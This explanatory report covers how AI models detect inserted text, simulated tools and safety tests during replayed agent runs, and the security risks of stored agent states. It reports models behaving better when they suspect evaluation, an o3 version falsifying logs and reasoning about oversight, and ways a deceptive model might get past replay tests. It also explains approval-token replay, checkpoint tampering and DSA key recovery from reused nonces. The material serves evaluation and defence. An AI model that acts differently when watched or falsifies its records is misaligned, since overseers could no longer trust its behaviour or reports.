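The forecasts and incident re-runs described so far assume that a model treats a replay like the original situation. But it might notice that it didn't write the earlier turns, that its surroundings are simulated, or that the task looks like a test. Which of these it can notice depends partly on whose run it is continuing.

| What the model might notice | Continuing its own run | Continuing another model's run |
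|---|---|---|
| It didn't write the earlier turns | Only if someone edited the record or software changed its format | Possible at every earlier turn |
| Its surroundings are simulated | Possible once simulated tools respond | The same |
| The task looks like a test | About as likely as in the original run, if the replay adds no new clues | The same, though odd earlier turns may be a clue |

A prefill is text that a developer inserts as if the model had written it, so researchers call the first kind of recognition prefill awareness. They call the third kind evaluation awareness. A model can have one without the others. *Trilemma* (2026), a test of open-weight models acting for employees in a simulated workplace, found that 38 of 350 agents believed their surroundings were a simulation but went no further. Most of them had noticed the simulated clock.

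### Text the model didn't write

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise inserted text. They used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, because a model may back away from harmful text simply for being harmful. They asked each of 1,527 questions in seven wordings and, for each model, kept those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

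The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model didn't prefer. This was a piece of reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked whether it had written all of its earlier text or someone had inserted part of it. They counted it as detection when the model correctly answered that text had been inserted. They counted resistance separately, meaning the model moved away from the inserted position, whether or not it recognised the insertion.

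| Text inserted into Opus 4.5's turn | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own unaltered answers, so a habit of denying authorship doesn't explain these detections. The table also shows that detection and resistance were often separate, in that one often occurred without the other. Detection depended mostly on the style of the inserted text, while resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed.

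Opus 4.5 itself wrote the inserted text in the table, under an instruction to argue for the other side. So a prefix from the same model can still seem foreign if the model wrote it under different instructions.

These rates are low partly because the model had to answer immediately. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning. That figure may not apply to ordinary agent records. Wang and colleagues couldn't insert text into the model's hidden reasoning, so they put it in the visible answer behind a tag marking it as thinking. When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure, mainly this tag, in 97% of its explanations.

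Models rarely mention tampering unless asked about it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one turn in ordinary conversations and gave them to 14 models. When asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a replaced turn a higher rating than an original one about 80% of the time. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of its responses.

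Inserted text may affect a model even if the model never mentions it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, was three to four times lower when models read their own text than when they read text from elsewhere. Explicit detection worked differently. To decide whether someone had inserted the start of an answer, a Llama model compared the answer's topic with the one it had settled on while reading the question. When the researchers altered the stored topic, the model's judgment reversed.

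The two processes may explain why models often resist text without identifying it as foreign. If foreign text makes a model less certain, it may change the spread of resampled continuations and therefore the estimated rate of a bad action. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older open models, so the size of this effect in a long agent run is unknown.

### Runs that began with misbehaviour

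Some safety tests start a model partway through a run in which an agent has already done something seriously wrong, and check whether the model carries on. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic runs of this kind, with actions such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of the company. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of the runs that the earlier turns were not its own.

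The 88% figure has no corresponding false-alarm rate. A model that disowned all bad behaviour, including its own, could also score 88%. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require genuine runs in which Opus 4.5 had behaved just as badly, and those are hard to obtain.

Another result suggests that a model can reject bad text without recognising that someone else wrote it. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the reasoning inserted against its usual answer, compared with 49% on the trivial questions. But its ability to tell inserted reasoning from its own fell almost to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the text its own mistake, and essentially never identified the text as inserted.

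Wang and colleagues also showed models complete runs on harmless tasks, some their own and some from other models. Three things distorted the answers:

- **Hidden formatting tags.** When the testing software reloaded some saved runs, it added an encoded tag to the assistant's messages. The tag was invisible in the normal viewer but visible to the model, and Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that it hadn't written them. Removing the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding tasks.
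- **Task failure.** GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim a coding run if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process".
- **A general tendency to disown.** Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost every coding run, including most of its own successful ones. Without its own runs for comparison, it would have looked like an excellent detector.

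Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. On coding runs, Opus 4.5's average accuracy across its own and other models' runs was 80% with one wording and 52% with another; guessing would give 50%. A detection rate measured with only one wording is therefore weak evidence of what a model can detect.

### Why resampled chats look real

OpenAI's results for resampled chats are more reassuring. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 wrote new replies at points in its own past conversations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read whole conversations and classified each as real use or an evaluation. They classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of resampled ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of runs in each of six groups of traditional tests.

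The copies relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations they misclassified came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while replying showed the same pattern, mentioning a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of resampled ones and 26.8% of runs from tests for scheming.

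These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. OpenAI's prefixes were genuine GPT-5.2 conversations, so they contained no inserted text to detect. The copies also judged whether a conversation looked like real use, not who had written each turn. A chat can contain another model's replies and still be real, for example when a user switches models halfway through. In their main test, Wang and colleagues also told models that someone might have tampered with the text, while OpenAI gave no such hint.

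OpenAI also tested prefixes from another model. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 turns, compared with 2.2 in its own real conversations after release. The older model's text therefore doesn't seem to have made GPT-5.4 much more likely to mention an evaluation. GPT-5.4 might still have recognized that another model had written the text if asked.

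### Long runs with tools

The 5.12% figure comes from chats in which the model wrote one new reply, so it doesn't show that long runs with tools are equally hard to recognise. OpenAI's tool simulator nearly fooled a judge in coding runs, but it had to simulate only the final turn. If a replay starts at an early step, the simulator has to invent much more. If each simulated result independently had a 1% chance of revealing the replay, at least one of 100 results would reveal it in about 63% of runs.

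Fully simulated runs are much easier to recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a real transcript and a simulated one from Petri, the auditing tool used in the incident investigations, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 10% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

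Part of that gap comes from subject matter, because safety tests often involve dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary use. To remove this difference, the researchers took the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and had Petri simulate the rest. Even with the better of two techniques for improving realism, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each judged the simulated session more realistic in less than 20% of comparisons. Both versions had the same task, so the remaining clues came from how the simulation unfolded.

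Models don't always become more suspicious in longer runs. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot-control tasks. Where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-turn episodes, but in only 6% of episodes where it acted repeatedly and saw the results. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so this pattern may not hold for others.

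Recent models vary widely in how often they suspect that their tools are simulated. In the hacking scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. The rate was under 10% for the other models tested, including GPT-5.5 and the newest Claude models. Among these three OpenAI models, each newer one was suspicious more often.

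Models can recognise far more than they mention unprompted. Claude Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned an alignment test while it worked, but when asked afterwards, it correctly identified the task as one in 45% of its answers. *SayDo* found no sign of evaluation awareness in Claude Fable 5.2, but only summaries of that model's reasoning were available, and these can leave out a passing suspicion.

These newer figures cover simulations and tests, not inserted text. The newest models in Wang and colleagues' study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders can't easily repeat the study on every later model because many services don't let them insert text as if the model had written it. Only 23 of the 75 combinations of model and provider that the team tried continued an inserted sentence properly.

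### How much a clean replay is worth

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of replays as tests, it will misbehave in 1% of all replays, and the evaluator will underestimate the real rate fivefold. Running more replays of the same kind won't correct the underestimate.

Clean results are also weaker evidence if the model can recognise replays. A hundred clean replays would normally rule out misbehaviour rates above about 3%, by the 5% standard used earlier. If the model recognised 80 of them as replays, the remaining 20 rule out only rates above about 14%, and the evaluator usually doesn't know which 20 those were.

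It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises an evaluation. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others. But the episodes where it was suspicious may also have contained more obvious hazards, which would themselves make the model more careful. In one case a model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was meant to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it.

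*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with differing results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A replay that the model recognises can therefore still be useful, but an evaluator who hasn't measured the effect of recognition on that model can't assume it made no difference.

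A model can also behave well because it expects someone to check, without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations.

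Training can make this reasoning harder to see. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training falsified logs in 95.2% of runs and showed metagaming in 54.9%. In the released version, the rates were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

There is a good argument that even imperfect replays constrain a deceptive model. To pass tests that begin with misbehaviour while still misbehaving in real use, the model would have to reliably recognise the inserted runs and object to them, but never object to a real bad run of its own. The detection rates above suggest that Opus 4.5 could not do this consistently. However, a model needs less skill to avoid being caught by a single replay, especially one with a hidden tag in every message.

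### Making replays harder to recognise

The easiest remedy is clean formatting. Evaluators should inspect the raw request that reaches the model, because the normal viewer hid the tags that Opus 4.5 detected. They should also check that saved and reloaded messages use the same tool format as the original.

The next option is to use prefixes that the tested model wrote under normal conditions. If an evaluator has to insert text, examples of the model's natural style help. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its own ordinary answers to imitate while it wrote the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Resistance fell less. Having one model imitate another did not work as well, and in their conversation experiment it made several models slightly more suspicious. A new model may not have natural prefixes yet, in which case a developer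 can only use an older model's text and test how much that matters.

Faithful tools are harder to provide. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside the real software that coding agents use, such as Claude Code, and simulated only what came through it. In coding tests, this raised the simulation's win rate from 9% to 21% with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but only from 2% to 3% with Opus 4.8. They also had a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated action and choose the most realistic version. Used alone, this second technique helped with every model tested, but the scenarios drifted further from what the test was meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5.

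In one version of that second technique, Claude Opus 4.7's score for openly expressed suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%. But when asked to compare a real transcript with a simulated one, the model still identified the real one 89% of the time. An evaluator who measured only open suspicion would have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost solved.

Replaying real runs avoids much of this work. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa that replays real agent runs and adds an evaluation prompt at the end. The history is real, but the added prompt may still look like a test.

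Evaluators should also publish detection rates alongside behavioural results. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. A useful report would also include the model's answers about its own untouched runs, since Opus 4.6's results are misleading without them, and results for several wordings of the question. Evaluators should ask the question in a separate copy of the run or after the run has ended. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance about inserted text, its detection rates rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, but in one setting it abandoned its genuine earlier answer in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

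## What risks do stored agent states create?

Replays are most convincing when they continue a complete, unedited record of a real run, so investigators have good reason to keep everything. But a complete record of the invoice agent's work contains bank details, suppliers' letters and possibly the password to the company's mailbox. A thief would get all of this. Anyone who can alter the record, or choose which old state to restore, can influence what the agent does next.

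### Secrets in transcripts and memory

A recording copies prompts, agent state and tool arguments, and Chawla and Koul warn that it may contain secrets or personal data. These usually get there through ordinary use, such as when a user pastes a key into a request, or when the agent opens a settings file and the harness adds the contents to the conversation.

File checkpoints can also copy secrets that a programmer has kept out of the project's history. Programmers often store keys in a local file that Git doesn't track, to avoid publishing them with the code. A checkpoint that covers untracked files, as Cline's does, may include that file unless the tool has a rule to skip it.

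Whole-machine snapshots, such as E2B's, also capture keys that exist only in memory. If a program is logged in to a bank when the snapshot is taken, every sandbox started from that snapshot begins with the same session key.

Chronicle removes secrets before it writes any record. Removing them later would be less reliable because backups might already contain unredacted copies. Redaction works much better on text than on memory, because a restored program needs its session key to continue, and overwriting part of its memory could crash it. For whole-machine snapshots, it is safer to keep valuable keys out of the machine. A gateway outside the sandbox can add the bank password to each permitted request. The snapshot then contains the invoices but not the password.

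Encrypting checkpoints keeps the full record available and protects it if someone steals the disk. But the harness needs the decryption key for every restore, so an attacker who takes over the harness can read the checkpoints too. A company can reduce this risk by giving the keys to a separate service that decrypts an old checkpoint only after a second person approves, though this slows recovery.

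Short retention limits how much a leak exposes. If a company deletes snapshots after a week, a thief gets one week of invoices instead of several years of them. Short-lived credentials also help, because a key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who steals yesterday's snapshot. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent's cached credential can still grant access long after the user meant it to expire.

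### What redaction costs an investigator

One of Chronicle's six test incidents is a payout to a substituted account. If a recorder replaced every account number with the word "removed", the record would no longer show that the account had changed. The investigator only needs to know that the numbers differ, so a recorder can give each number its own label, such as "account 1" and "account 2". Chawla and Koul report that their redaction keeps the structure that their tests check. A plain hash, a fingerprint computed from the number's digits, would be a poor label because a thief could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers within minutes and look for a match.

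Chronicle also strips out volatile fields, such as times and request numbers, which change from run to run. This makes recordings easier to compare, but an investigator may need those fields to match a recording against the bank's own log.

Redacting secrets from stored states can ruin a resampling experiment. Suppose an agent copied a password from a server log into a team chat. If the stored prefix has a placeholder where the password was, the model has no password to leak, and 200 new samples will all look safe. The placeholder may also reveal to the model that someone edited the history. The investigator could insert a fake password in the same format, which restores the opportunity to leak but still changes the prefix slightly.

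Operators can't redact secrets from parts of a stored state that they can't read. The encrypted reasoning that Codex receives, for example, might repeat a secret from the prompt. The operator can only keep that reasoning or drop it, and dropping it changes what the model has to work from. Automatic filters also miss some secrets, and one that recognises 99% of them leaves about 50 in a store that contains 5,000. A sensible compromise is to give developers a redacted copy for everyday debugging and keep an encrypted original for a short time in case of an incident.

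### How long tools keep checkpoints

A developer who keeps the default settings may store far more than they intended. The first four rows below come from Wu and colleagues, and the last comes from Nous Research.

| Tool | What a checkpoint contains | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation and intermediate results | No limit |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | No limit unless the developer sets a maximum number |
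| Cline | Files in the workspace | No limit |
| E2B | The sandbox's disk and memory | Until someone deletes it |
| Hermes (off by default) | Project files | 20 per project and 500 MB in total; removed after 7 days without activity in the project |

Hermes's automatic cleanup skips any project whose folder it can't find, because the folder might be on a disconnected drive. A user who deletes a project to get rid of sensitive files may therefore leave copies in the checkpoint store until they run a cleanup command. The size limit doesn't solve this, since Hermes always keeps at least one snapshot per project.

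### Approvals that come back

A manager's approval can reach an agent as a token, a short piece of data with a digital signature. The signature proves that the approval service issued the token, but doesn't show whether anyone has used it. After a rollback, the agent may therefore hold a token that looks valid but that it has already used.

Zheng and colleagues describe how a dishonest employee could exploit a stored agent state. The employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data after a legitimate privacy request, and a manager approves. Once the agent has deleted the data, the employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The only approval on record is for the first customer.

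In one test, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the server checked only the signature. When the server also tracked which tokens had been used, it refused every attempt. Two attempts would be far too few to estimate how a model behaves, but a signature check returns the same result for the same token every time, so the sample size matters less. The test doesn't show how many real approval services check only the signature.

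A token that names the customer would stop this fraud, because the server could refuse to apply it to anyone else. But someone could still repeat the approved action, for example by making a second $400 payment on the same invoice, so the server would still have to track which tokens have been used. If a token has already been used, ACRFence's design also warns the agent before it tries to use the token.

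Tracking works only if a restore leaves the list of spent tokens unchanged. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing passwords and keys. A user reported that a single-use token used to create a snapshot reappeared in the restored database and could not be revoked. The token was probably still valid when Vault copied its database. In such a case, the restore also rolls back the service that tracks which tokens are spent.

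A restored copy can also cancel permissions that people are still using. HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot* tells administrators to test restores on an isolated network, partly because the test copy might revoke live credentials for other companies' services. Investigators who restore an agent should take the same precaution, since the agent may resume an unfinished task with keys that still work.

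### Repeated random numbers

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs diverged because the snapshots omitted the position in a random number sequence. A snapshot of a machine's whole memory usually includes that position, so two machines that start from the same snapshot can produce the same "random" numbers.

This is dangerous in cryptography. DSA, a widely known method for digital signatures, requires a fresh secret number *k* for every signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the message's hash and *x* is the signer's private key, then:

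*s* = (*h* + *x* · *r*) / *k*

Since *r* depends only on *k*, two copies of a machine that draw the same *k* also produce the same *r*. If they sign different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key:

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂), and then *x* = (*s*₁ · *k* − *h*₁) / *r*

If *x* = 5, *k* = 2 and *r* = 4, messages with hashes 6 and 10 get *s* values of 13 and 15. An outsider can compute *k* = (6 − 10) / (13 − 15) = 2, and then *x* = (13 × 2 − 6) / 4 = 5. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime, but the same steps work. Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek showed in 2010 that reusing a virtual machine's snapshot could expose a web server's signing key in this way.

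Some virtual-machine software now gives each restored copy a new identifier, which the operating system mixes into its random number generator. A program that keeps its own generator in memory may not detect the change, so the operator has to restart it or give it fresh randomness. The operator can also sign messages on a separate machine that nobody rolls back.

Repeated numbers can also cause mistakes without an attacker. Suppose the harness generates a random reference for each payment, and an operator starts two sandboxes from one snapshot to pay two invoices. Both payments may get the same reference. A bank that uses references to detect duplicates could then block the second payment, leaving one supplier unpaid.

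The problem affects resampling too. If the simulated tools in 40 restored copies all fail at the same moment, the copies are closer to one test of that failure than to 40. The model's own randomness is usually unaffected, because the model runs on the provider's servers, outside the snapshot.

### Altered, missing and outdated records

A person who wants to hide the invoice agent's second payment could change the amount in the stored transcript, delete the entry, or restore a genuine checkpoint from before the payment, which has no record of it. A digital signature on each entry exposes the changed amount, unless the person has the signing key. It doesn't expose the deletion or the restored checkpoint, because the remaining entries and the old checkpoint still pass the signature check.

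Faked records are a practical concern, since METR found spoofed transcripts when it investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Outdated records are harder to recognise because they contain nothing false. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent removes malware and a scan then comes back clean. A rollback restores the infected files but keeps the scan result, so the agent may release the malware as verified software. Wu and colleagues demonstrated a malware-verification bypass on Hermes.

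One defence is to store a fingerprint of the scanned files with the scan result and check it against the current files before release. The infected files would have a different fingerprint, so the old result would no longer count. For a whole checkpoint, the system can keep a counter outside the recovery boundary and increase it with each save. A checkpoint with a lower number than the counter is out of date. The system can still allow legitimate rollbacks, but whoever performs one has to do so openly.

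### A chain of hashes

A hash chain makes edits and deletions easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always has the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that matches it. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the previous entry's hash:

*H*ₙ = hash( *H*ₙ₋₁, entry *n* )

The table shows a log with three entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

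| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves $400 for invoice 118 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent pays $400 under reference A | 7c1e | b302 |
| 3 | Agent pays $400 under reference B | b302 | 95fa |

If someone changes the amount in entry 2, its text no longer hashes to b302. If they delete entry 2, entry 3 refers to a missing hash. An auditor can find either change by recalculating the hashes from the start.

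Deleting entry 3 leaves no such sign, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. Someone with full access to the log can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash. The only way to detect either change is to compare the log's last hash with a copy of the original last hash, 95fa, kept somewhere else.

Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to rewrite that copy. An agent with administrator access could change both the log and a hash stored beside it, and a company might want to hide an embarrassing payment. The company could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor would learn nothing about the invoices, but any later change to the entries the hash covers would be detectable. New entries would be unprotected until the next hash is sent, up to an hour later.

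A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that every action produced an entry. The program that executes the tool calls should therefore write the log, because an agent that writes its own could leave things out. The log should also be stored outside the state that a rollback restores. Otherwise, an ordinary rollback would delete its latest entries and look like tampering.

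### Checkpoints that run code

Loading a checkpoint can itself be dangerous. To save one, a program converts the objects in its memory into a string of bytes, and to load it, the program rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Some formats let the bytes specify which kind of object to build or which function to call. With such a format, an attacker who controls the bytes can make the program run their own code when it loads the checkpoint.

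Published security advisories describe several such flaws in LangGraph. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes one in the default software for saving and loading checkpoints. An attacker who could get an application to save malicious content in a particular format might be able to run any Python code when the application loaded it. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint package fixed this by no longer rebuilding custom objects from that format. OSV's *LangGraph* (February 2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a related problem in an optional cache of reusable results.

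GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) describes a third flaw, in another checkpoint format. To exploit it, an attacker must already be able to change stored checkpoints, for example after breaking into the database. The attacker could then gain control of the application that runs the agent and access to any cloud credentials it can read. LangGraph's developers knew of no real attack and no practical way to carry one out against existing deployments.

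Their remedy is an allowlist of object types that LangGraph may rebuild. By default, however, LangGraph still loads types that aren't on the list and only logs a warning, so a developer who installs the update also has to switch on strict mode to block them. Even then, some storage add-ons don't support the list, and custom loading code can bypass it.

A fourth flaw became public in June 2026, and attackers again needed write access to the stored checkpoints to exploit it. According to OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), the fix limits how the software can rebuild objects, but some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as raw data instead of the original objects. An investigator may therefore need the old, vulnerable software to load an old checkpoint properly.

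OSV rates this fourth flaw as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10, and notes that if an attacker has the access needed to exploit it, a serious incident has usually already happened. This is less reassuring for investigators, because their work starts after a serious incident. If the agent under investigation ran on the machine that stored its checkpoints, it may have been able to change them. Outside reviewers also have to load files that someone else supplies. Investigators and reviewers should check the files against a trusted hash, if one exists, and load them on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

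### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not qualify.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

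Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* describes the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards on how to comply are still in development, so it is unclear how much detail an agent's log will need. Article 12 refers to events, which suggests that a record of tool calls, approvals and rollbacks might be enough, without full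 transcripts or memory snapshots.

Six months may also be too short for an investigation. Anthropic found its fourth security incident about seven months after it happened, and a company that deleted transcripts as soon as the law allowed would no longer have had the ones from the incident.

### Erasing one person's data

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, by contrast requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, erase it on request. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. However, the GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data it is legally required to keep. A company may therefore be able to keep a supplier's name in a required log, but it would find it harder to justify keeping the same name in a memory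 snapshot saved only because it might be useful one day.

Removing one person's data from stored agent states is also difficult. An operator can cut a name out of a transcript, but usually has to delete a whole memory snapshot to remove a person's address from it. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it, such as a summary in the agent's memory.

Erasure would also break a simple hash chain, because an auditor needs the text of every entry to recalculate it. The company can avoid this by chaining a hash of each entry instead of its text, so that it can delete the text and keep the hash. Someone could still guess a short entry and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the company should hash a random number along with the text and delete both together.

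A rollback can undo an erasure. If a company deletes a customer's data at their request on Tuesday and an operator restores Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday, the data comes back, and the restored agent has no record of the request. The company therefore needs to keep a list of erasures where rollbacks can't change it, and repeat those erasures after every restore, before the agent resumes work.
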